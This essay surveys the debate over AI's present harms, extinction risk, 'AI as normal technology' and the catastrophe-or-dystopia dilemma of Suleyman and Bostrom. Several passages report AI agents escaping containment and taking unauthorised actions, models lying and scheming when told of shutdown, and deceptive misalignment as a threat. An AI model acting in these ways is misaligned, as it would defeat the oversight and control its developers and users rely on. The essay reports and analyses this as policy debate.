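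Many of those harms happen at work. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at Gebru's institute, calls AI "a cudgel against the working class" in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (Hayes, 2026). Hayes adds that AI's great promise to business is to eliminate workers, but employers far more often use it to watch, control and devalue them. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (James O'Sullivan, December 2025) describes Amazon warehouses where handheld devices set workers' routes, monitor their bathroom breaks and automatically fire people who fall behind. It also describes the hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, who look at images of child abuse and violence all day to train software to filter out such images.

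Gebru's own research concerns bias. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her in 2020 over a paper on the financial cost and environmental impact of large language models and their tendency to promote racism. She argues that models learn from an internet that over-represents Western and male views, and so entrench existing inequalities. The AI Now Institute is more concerned with who holds power. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* accuses "tech oligarchs" of using AI to justify breaking up parts of the US federal government, raiding citizens' data in the name of efficiency, and redirecting the energy supply to their own technology.

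Putting present harms first requires a further argument. Richards and colleagues argue that attention is limited, because governments pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but gets relatively little funding. They also compare the case for prioritizing AI extinction risk to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty, however unlikely, outweighs everything else.

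Pascal's wager is a good objection to arguments that multiply by infinity, but not to a calculation with finite numbers, such as a 0.6% chance of losing 8.3 billion lives. The asteroid comparison isn't much help either. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and governments still pay to track them. In 2022, NASA changed the orbit of a small one to test whether it could.

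A better reason for putting present harms first is that people know what to do about them. O’Sullivan lists regulating algorithmic management, supporting content moderators, limiting surveillance and auditing systems for bias, all ordinary political tasks. By contrast, Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. This reason holds even if the extinction forecasts are right, but it supports prioritizing particular measures rather than a whole category of harm. Some measures against catastrophe are simple, such as checking who orders synthetic DNA, while discrimination in lending has persisted despite decades of laws against it.

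Richards and colleagues also claim that work on existential risk may hinder work on known harms, but never the reverse. One of their own examples suggests otherwise. They accept that limits on the open release of AI models make sense for preventing a runaway AI, but object that such limits could hamper transparency and help monopolies. If so, insisting on open release to protect transparency and competition could also make a runaway AI harder to prevent. The two framings therefore lead to opposite policies on open release.

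### How much attention extinction deserves

In autumn 2026, three writers made the case to a general audience for focusing on AI's present harms, but they disagreed about how much attention to leave for the risk of extinction. Lennard (2026) leaves the least. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, she says she thinks speculating about what technology billionaires believe is a waste of time, and calls talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for them whatever they believe.

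In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic says people should investigate the Hugging Face incident and worry about rogue agents, but he thinks the debate about them is largely beside the point because AI does immense harm by being unreliable. His main example is a chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship, which nearly led US forces to board it. He points out that a war between the US and China could turn nuclear and threaten humanity's survival. His argument therefore still involves existential risk, but from today's faulty software rather than a future superintelligence.

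In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Nicholas Grossman (2026) says existential risk "deserves some attention" but objects to fixating on it when there are proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology. (He repeats the mistake of crediting the 10% estimate to the researcher who resigned.) He thinks many of the problems come from people overrating AI. This is a useful corrective, but it doesn't apply to every case he lists. In some, chatbots give people accurate but harmful information, and a more capable model could be worse in that respect.

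Other writers on the left agree about the industry's power but reject the conclusion that extinction is a distraction. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, tells readers of The Nation to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Leigh Phillips, in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), wants organised labour and state regulation to confront the danger together. Garrison Lovely argues in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that managing existential risk will require taking on the AI industry's concentrated power. Some critics outside the left also put present harms first. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* dismisses the extinction scenarios as science fiction but holds that AI in policing and security threatens civil rights.

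### Who gains from the warning

O'Sullivan gives the fullest account of how talk of extinction might serve those who build AI. If AI could destroy the world, the people who understand it become indispensable guardians. Investors accept enormous valuations because ordinary business standards seem petty when the product may be humanity's last invention. And if the danger is urgent and too technical for voters, democratic oversight seems optional. The usual forecast of AGI in five to twenty years is also convenient, because it is close enough to justify investment now but far enough away to put off accountability. O'Sullivan insists that none of this depends on whether AGI arrives.

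O'Sullivan's main case study is OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Sam Altman over doubts about his candour, employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and Altman returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that the company's mission was about profit and never about saving humanity. The episode shows that a board with a safety mandate lost to people with money at stake, but not that the mandate was a pretence. People who fear catastrophe cite similar episodes when they argue that commercial competition will override good intentions.

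Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953. Faced with evidence that smoking was harmful, the cigarette makers called for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the public with possible future risks. The contrast is real, but announcing that a product may kill everyone could be a clever new strategy, or the people announcing it could believe it and be willing to lose something by saying so. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell during the September warnings, which would be odd if the warnings were a sales pitch.

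She also finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. The polls show that opposition came first, but it had been strong for about six months by then, and the July hack and Coxon's resignation explain the timing of the warnings at least as well. Gebru's version is harder to test, because it uses the same motive to explain opposite decisions, so neither decision can confirm it. She told Duran that the companies had been amplifying the rhetoric ahead of selling shares to the public, and that they were now using it as an excuse *not* to sell them.

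### What a motive can prove

If a speaker benefits from a claim, that is a reason to check the claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 6%, and then hears an AI company warn of one. If the company would have been just as likely to give the warning without any real danger, the warning isn't evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 6% rather than fall.

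Warnings from people with nothing to gain are stronger evidence. Suppose such a person is four times as likely to give the warning if the danger is real as if it isn't. The warning then raises the odds from 6:94 to 24:94, and the probability from 6% to about 20%. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Bengio is a university professor, and MIRI wants a worldwide halt that would stop the leading companies from building their main product. The profit motive doesn't predict the behaviour of company heads very well either, because Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang also profit from AI and declined to join the September call.

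These witnesses are less independent than they look, even those who have left their companies. Many of them have read the same books and belong to the same circles, so ten warnings amount to fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence. O'Sullivan adds that donors from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, have put significant money into AI safety research, and that young researchers follow money and prestige.

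But critics of the extinction argument have interests too. The Noema essay playing down extinction had four authors, one of whom was a vice president at Google, and Gebru and Hanna have both written books about AI hype. These interests don't weaken the critics' arguments, and readers should judge the extinction argument by its premises too.

Motive matters much more when the person giving the warning also proposes the remedy. In a Democracy Now! interview, Gebru accused the companies of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody holds them "liable through existing laws". *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports that President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House two days before the interview. That fits Gebru's account, but Zuckerberg and Huang signed too, so companies evidently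 like voluntary rules whether or not their leaders talk about extinction. A voter could reasonably believe Dario Amodei about the danger and still want somebody else to write the law.

### Responsibility, evidence and law

This framing changes whom people blame when something goes wrong. In a Wired interview quoted by Moskovitz (2026), Gebru mocked the idea that models "went rogue" by asking, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" When a bridge collapses, people ask who built such a flimsy bridge. On this view, the company that trains a model and the organisation that uses it are both responsible for what it does. Grossman gives the example of UnitedHealth, an insurer that allegedly used a highly error-prone AI model to deny claims. A patient who loses cover needs to know who approved that system, not whether the software had goals.

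The bridge is a good analogy for responsibility but a poor one for prediction, because engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear, while nobody can calculate everything a large model will do. This unpredictability strengthens the case for blaming the company that built the model, since it released something it didn't fully understand. It also worries people who fear loss of control.

The framing also changes what counts as evidence. Critics trust records of what has already happened, such as court cases, audits, error rates and workers' testimony, over forecasts and surveys of expert opinion. In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the extinction scenarios thin, "we'd say even nonexistent". Gebru also distrusts much of the industry's research. She told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that her field was "corporate-driven and sloppy", and that researchers neglected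 basic practices such as documenting their work and keeping test data separate from training data. These are good standards for any claim about AI, including claims about its benefits. But records of past harm can't include a kind of disaster that has never happened, so insisting on such records would mean waiting for the first one to occur.

People who hold this view turn first to liability, labour and civil rights law because these laws already exist. An injured patient, a dismissed warehouse worker or a rejected borrower can often bring a case against a named defendant now, without persuading a judge that superintelligence is either near or impossible. Companies also have less chance to shape laws that predate their products. O’Sullivan reports that unions have negotiated clauses on algorithmic management and pushed for the right to audit workplace systems. The computer scientists Arvind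 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour building on existing institutions, because they regard AI as a normal technology.

Lawsuits come after the injury, though, and they need a survivor to sue and a defendant who can pay. No AI company could compensate the victims of a manufactured pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit gives companies too little reason to prevent one. Some harms need rules that apply in advance. O'Sullivan suggests requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it, and limiting the most dangerous research through international agreements. Many people who fear extinction are asking for the same measures.

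## The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give a reason to think existing law and institutions can keep up with AI. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal", and deny only that AI is like a separate species beyond human control. They offer this view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI. They consider the prediction the median outcome but don't attach a probability to it.

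Narayanan and Kapoor reject both "utopian and dystopian visions" of AI. They use "dystopian" for visions in which a superintelligent machine escapes control, which most people in this debate would call a catastrophe. But they take the fear of an oppressive society seriously, and list mass surveillance, inequality, concentration of power and support for authoritarian rule among the harms that a normal technology could bring.

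### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three things that people often lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption happens when people and organisations start using the products, which often requires them to change how they work. A sudden jump in invention doesn't speed up the other two by the same amount. Electric power did little for American productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factories didn't gain much from it until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

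Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The authors had earlier studied about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Newer methods are harder to check. A sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis.

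Even where the stakes are low, the number of people with access to AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users turned to those models on any given day.

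### Intelligence and power

The argument about control relies on distinguishing intelligence from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically much like their prehistoric ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people working with AI, and they call the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

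"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's capabilities will keep growing, but argues that capability doesn't have to turn into power. Organisations can limit what a system has access to, monitor it and stop it when it misbehaves. The paper predicts that this kind of supervision will make up a growing share of human work, and that market forces will drive the change because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

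Comparing AI with people who use AI assumes that the people still contribute something. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people contribute little in chess, because a human partner can't do much better than play the engine's moves. They expect few real-world tasks to become like chess, and name forecasting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests as two that won't. If many tasks did, human supervisors would mostly be approving decisions they couldn't improve on or properly check. Control would then depend on whether the AI was trustworthy, and the argument was meant to avoid that problem.

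### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the companies that build and use AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, with regulation filling the gaps the market leaves. They treat arms races between companies as an old problem. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies all cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. Social media has turned out worse, because it is hard to prove that a company's feed caused a particular harm, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble it.

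"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries have less reason to race, because a country with lax rules mostly hurts its own people. Nuclear power, unlike nuclear weapons, never set off an arms race. But the paper explicitly leaves out military AI, a large omission that excludes the drone war Critch and Tsimerman imagine and much of what critics of state power fear.

On misuse, "AI as Normal Technology" argues that a marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email. Training models to refuse harmful requests will therefore either block honest users or miss attackers who split the job into innocent-looking steps. The paper argues for relying mainly on defences that act later in an attack, such as email filters, secure browsers and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials.

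In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that further research could show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements effectively ruled out an impact. No measurement could rule out nuclear war in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that misalignment would become catastrophic, because organisations try systems out on small jobs before trusting them with large ones. For example, if a robot robbed a shop to get paperclips quickly, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. A more capable system might pretend to behave well until it had enough power to stop, but they consider such deception an engineering problem and say AI can help detect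 it.

The main reply was the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by writers who also worked on *AI 2027*. In that scenario, published the same month as the essay, AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. The reply disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claims that speculative risks deserve less priority and that people can control AI without aligning it. The asteroid comparison supports the reply in one respect. Astronomers could keep measuring YR4 without making it more dangerous, but companies learn much of what they know about misalignment by building stronger systems.

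### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Governments could try to reduce the risks of powerful AI through nonproliferation, which limits who can have it, or resilience, which limits the damage no matter who has it. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience. Nonproliferation could involve restricting chip exports, licensing powerful models, or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many organisations already know how to build capable models and that training keeps getting cheaper, so governments would need increasingly draconian measures to keep the same limits in place.

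"AI as Normal Technology" argues that nonproliferation, which means restricting who can have powerful AI models, would be dangerous even if it worked. A few companies would control the best models, and only their own researchers could study them closely. A flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone then leaked a model's weights, the policy would fail, and society would be vulnerable because it had neglected its other defences.

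The writer Derek Thompson challenged this part of the argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted that AI's economic effects looked normal so far but thought its cyber and biological risks might justify extraordinary government powers. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agree that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything, so slow adoption gives no protection against misuse. Their case therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Tools that find software flaws faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they eventually strengthened defence because defenders could run them on their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may upset this balance for a time and put schools, hospitals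 and power grids at real risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan also allow that restricting access may help, but they think it would do so for a few months at most before open-weight models catch up. Those months could be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems, so restriction and resilience are less opposed than the 2025 essay suggested. Resilience is also far harder for governments than restricting a handful of companies, because it takes new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this.

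Some of the proposals in "AI as Normal Technology", including early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, would help on almost any view of AI. Others, such as encouraging open-weight models, would make a superintelligence harder to control, as the paper acknowledges. It advises governments to go ahead cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a change of course on open-weight models might come too late.

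### The forecast since 2025

Fast progress doesn't by itself refute the forecast that AI will be a normal technology, because the forecast allows for it. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by writers from both sides published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, says it is possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will outscore the best human experts on all the leading benchmarks of the day. It also says that the world of early 2029 will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to "independently discover new science".

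In mathematics, that last forecast already looks wrong. Levent Alpöge and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis two years before the deadline, as Understanding AI reported in November 2026. The result wasn't fully independent, because Alpöge took part, and mathematics needs no laboratory. But a forecast that depends on those qualifications so early is doubtful.

The use of AI for coding challenges a more important premise, that adoption is slow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports Anthropic's claim that by May 2026 Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. He also reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI assistance. AI companies face few of the delays that slow adoption in a hospital. Adoption may therefore be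 slow in almost every industry but fast in the AI industry itself, where it speeds up the development of better AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor have taken the possibility of recursive self-improvement more seriously over time. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to it, and that achieving it would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" something like it causes a break with the past. That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, with measuring progress towards self-improvement first on its agenda. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research,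 expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by AI agents. The gap would explain why AI has advanced so quickly at writing proofs and programs, but it may not last.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has brought his forecast forward. In the joint statement, his median date for AI that can do virtually everything people can do was 2030. A year later, he expected superintelligence in 2027, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

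Recent cyber incidents weaken the premise that people keep control of AI. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents in which agents escaped their software containment and took unauthorised actions. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system must prove itself before anyone gives it more power, but this does not protect against agents that take access nobody gave them. At least one incident happened during a safety evaluation, so agents can escape before society adopts them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that better containment might have prevented all three incidents, but they had also predicted that organisations would have good enough reasons to build it.

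The premise of slow adoption has held up well in the wider economy. Thompson observed in May 2026 that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Six months later, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel described people adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable", though this was his impression rather than a measurement.

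### A third view

Kapoor and colleagues write that if AI is normal, inequality, surveillance and concentration of power matter far more than the catastrophic risks. Their essay can look like a compromise between people who fear catastrophe and people who stress social harm. They encourage this reading with a chart that plots AI's power to transform society against the obstacles to its effects, and they place themselves in the corner that takes both seriously. But the chart sorts people by what they expect AI to do and shows little about which risks they fear.

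They don't fit well among the social critics either. They want AI to spread through the economy, and they object to protecting existing professions and institutions for their own sake. Watters (2026) criticises the label itself in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education. The normal-technology position is best understood as a third view, with its own premises about how technology changes society.

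Narayanan and Kapoor warn that mixing their view with that of *AI 2027* could produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". But they say their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that a person can coherently accept one without the other, as Thompson does. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a mere tool but allows that the policy conclusions may be right. In the Asterisk statement, people who disagree deeply about the future endorse many of the same policies. They would keep current AI from controlling critical systems, require independent audits, and watch for secret, rapid AI self-improvement inside companies.

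Narayanan and Kapoor's case that society can avoid both catastrophe and oppression depends on their forecast that AI will remain a tool. If it does, they argue, resilience can limit disasters without giving anyone sweeping powers. But they agreed in the joint statement that their view would have failed if AI able to match top human experts at virtually everything arrived within a decade. They also accept in their original essay that defending against a superintelligence would require concentrated power and central control of AI, which resilience is meant to avoid.

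## The case for a narrow path between two bad outcomes

In *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar argue that once enough people have a cheap and powerful tool, the result will be either a catastrophe or the surveillance that could prevent one. Their argument applies even if AI remains a tool, though a superintelligence could make matters worse.

### How the dilemma arises

The argument starts with how useful technologies get cheaper and spread. Suleyman and Bhaskar count 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread around the world, and find that attempts to hold technology back have largely failed. The Ottoman Empire, for example, tried to keep out printing in Arabic and eventually gave up. The new wave of technology combines AI with synthetic biology, the design of living things. Suleyman and Bhaskar think four features make it especially hard to hold back: it suits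 almost any purpose, improves very fast, gives small groups disproportionate power and increasingly acts without human direction.

If everyone can use such a technology, a few people will use it to do enormous harm. Disrupting the world order once took an army or a large industry, but might soon take only a laptop or a local laboratory. In the interview *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Suleyman said this was the main near-term threat. He thought runaway superintelligence was a legitimate concern but perhaps a decade away, so his dilemma is mostly about misuse.

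A government that wanted to rule out such attacks would have to monitor every laboratory and computer. It could use the same surveillance to find dissidents and journalists as easily as terrorists. Dystopia here means a future order of total control rather than present harms.

Suleyman and Bhaskar don't consider giving up the technology a safe way to avoid both outcomes, because societies need new technology to deal with problems such as climate change and disease. In a passage from the book that Principus reproduces, Suleyman concludes that "sooner or later" a powerful generation of technology leads to catastrophe or dystopia. He thinks the chance of avoiding both shrinks as the technology becomes cheaper and more widespread.

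Each step is plausible, but the dilemma is inescapable only if all of them hold in a strong form. It would fail if defences such as vaccines and secure software kept up with attackers, which Narayanan and Kapoor are counting on, or if authorities could guard a few essential materials instead of watching everyone.

### What Suleyman means by containment

Suleyman's answer is containment, which he defines in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025) as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. Sometimes this means preventing the technology from spreading at all. In an interview for Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he said that keeping AI under human control will take the same kind of long-range plan as the Cold War, although technology isn't an adversary like the Soviet Union.

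The book ends with ten steps, which *AI's Wave* in Issues in Science and Technology lists in order. Suleyman wants an "Apollo program" for AI safety and biosafety, audits of whether safety measures work, and slower development, perhaps through export controls. He wants governments to build technology themselves, set standards, and negotiate treaties like those for nuclear weapons. He asks critics to become builders, companies to combine profit with a social purpose, engineers to commit to containment, and the public to form a movement for it. The last step is to make the other nine reinforce one another.

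None of this requires watching ordinary citizens, so the plan carries little risk of dystopia. But the argument starts from the threat of an attacker with a laptop or a home laboratory, who won't submit to an audit or sign a treaty. The ten steps would affect that person mostly indirectly, by making dangerous tools harder to get.

### The vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom had worked out much of the underlying logic a few years earlier in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper that compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back once it has drawn it.

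His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
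- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard couldn't have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have had the same idea, and a ban on nuclear physics would have made people wonder why. If one person in a million were willing to use such a bomb, there would be about 8,300 such people in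 the world today.

Easy bombs are one of four kinds of vulnerability in the paper.

| Vulnerability | How it leads to devastation | Bostrom's example | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing, in every country |
| Type 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do so | A nuclear power that can strike first and escape retaliation | Global governance |
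| Type 2b | A great many people gain from doing slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
| Type 0 | An invention has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution by whoever gets there first |

AI could create more than one of these. A model that guided a novice through making a pathogen would make mass destruction easier, and Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might tempt states to strike first. He also imagines a version of the first atomic test that resembles the race between AI companies. In it, careful calculations show a 1% chance that the explosion will ignite the atmosphere, and settling the question would take ten more years. The project's leaders would want to wait, but might go ahead for fear that Hitler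 would get the bomb first. Jacob Coxon described Anthropic's staff in similar terms.

Bostrom considers four general ways to make a vulnerable world safe. One is to stop technological development. He thinks this is hardly realistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he favours slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones.

Another option is to change people's motives, which would do little against easily made weapons. Nobody knows how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, but we can assume this threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale covering four powers of ten. Halving the number of willing attackers lowers that number by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would prevent devastation in only about 0.3/4, or 7.5%, of cases. Bostrom's rough figure is 5% or 10%.

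That leaves preventive policing to stop individuals and global governance to stop states. Some dangers require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone else.

To show how far such policing might go, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. Governments might have to build the system before they knew they needed it, because they could have only hours or days to react to a dangerous discovery.

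This is a thought experiment, not a proposal. Bostrom leaves the hypothesis open and does not judge whether such powers would do more good than harm. He warns that despots could use them to prevent rebellion, and that a harmful ideology that captured a world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He concludes that the possibility of a black ball is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against the opposing reasons.

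Suleyman's claim that powerful technology will eventually lead to catastrophe or dystopia is stronger than Bostrom's, which is only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the world is *not* vulnerable. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

### Chaos or lockdown

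Tristan Harris, who became known for warning about social media, brought the dilemma to a wider audience in a TED talk in April 2025. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025) draws two axes. Along the first, which Harris calls "Let It Rip", open models and deregulation spread AI's power to individuals, businesses and poorer countries. Fraudsters, hackers and people who want to make biological weapons get it too, and the probable result is chaos. Along the second, "Lock It Down", a few trusted companies or governments develop AI under heavy regulation. The probable result is dystopia, because whoever controls the technology could watch and control everybody else.

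Harris's "chaos" is broader than catastrophe, since it includes widespread deepfakes and scams that a society could survive. He also complains that people who want to spread AI's power don't like to talk about chaos, and people who want to centralise it don't like to talk about dystopia. That complaint is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour openness and admit its dangers.

Harris says that on the narrow path, power would be "matched with responsibility at every level". He suggests avoiding chaos by restricting manipulative AI companions for children and making developers liable for defective products, and avoiding dystopia by campaigning against pervasive surveillance and protecting whistleblowers. These measures are reasonable but small next to the dangers he describes, since product liability, for example, would not deter a terrorist with a pathogen.

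Harris mainly wants to persuade people that a better course is difficult but not impossible. He notes that countries agreed to ban nuclear tests, restrain the genetic editing of human embryos and protect the ozone layer, though a pessimist could have called each of those problems hopeless. The record is more mixed than he suggests. The superpowers kept building weapons after the test ban treaty of 1963, and by Bostrom's count had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. In 2018, a Chinese researcher announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. Harris concedes that AI is a much harder problem than any of these.

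His more important concession is that "all this assumes that AI's power is controllable". He doubts that it is, and mentions AI models that lied and schemed when told they would be shut down or replaced. Both of his axes are about who holds AI's power, but nobody holds the power of a system that has escaped control. A country could strike a perfect balance between spreading AI and centralising it and still lose control of it. The narrow path between chaos and dystopia therefore deals with misuse and concentration of power, but loss of control, which most worries Yudkowsky and Soares, needs a separate solution.

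Daniel Schmachtenberger's *In Search of the Third Attractor*, a pair of recorded conversations, describes how trying to avoid either failure can lead to the other. An attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards. As technology makes people better at both creating and destroying, he sees chaotic breakdown and the oppressive control that governments build in response as two likely attractors. Dismantling the controls would bring back the danger of breakdown.

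Schmachtenberger's search for a "third attractor" sets a higher standard than finding a narrow path, because an attractor would have to be stable, whereas a society might stay on a path for a while through skill or luck. Stability matters because a risk that looks small in any one year can become large over decades. If a society had a 2% chance each year of falling into either catastrophe or permanent dystopia, its chance of avoiding both for 50 years would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

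### Fear of catastrophe as a road to tyranny

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, thinks a world tyranny would come to power by exploiting the fear of catastrophe. He calls the catastrophe Armageddon and the world dictator or world state the Antichrist. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* (2024), he discusses two works of fiction from the early twentieth century in which such a figure takes over the world, though neither explains convincingly how. His own explanation, drawn from the period after 1945, is that people who are frightened enough of nuclear war, pandemics or AI might accept any government that promised them peace and safety.

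In a direct reply to Bostrom, Thiel says that stopping everyone from building dangerous AI would mean monitoring every keystroke, and that a world state with this power would have no rival to check it and would leave people nowhere to escape. Even that might not work, because the AI could still go wrong. He doesn't want to halt technology either, since he expects people in an economy without growth to become nastier and their governments more authoritarian. He faces much the same dilemma as Suleyman and also wants a third way, but his is hard to define. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife traces it to the *katechon*, a "restraining force" in one of Paul's letters, and notes that Paul never explains what it is.

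Thiel says people should worry about both dangers but much more about world tyranny, because nobody is worried about it. This argument is weak because Suleyman, Bostrom and Harris all worry about tyranny, and because neglect doesn't make a danger more likely, though it may be a reason to give it more attention. Tyranny could also arise without fear. Bostrom thinks society might drift into total surveillance without any shock, because collecting and analysing information keeps getting easier and more convenient.

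By July 2026, Thiel was applying the argument to particular people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reports that Thiel regards AI safety researchers such as Yudkowsky as the Antichrist's unwitting helpers, because the treaties and moratoriums they want would give a future tyrant the institutions to rule with. The concern is reasonable, because MIRI's proposed worldwide halt would need an authority able to enforce it everywhere.

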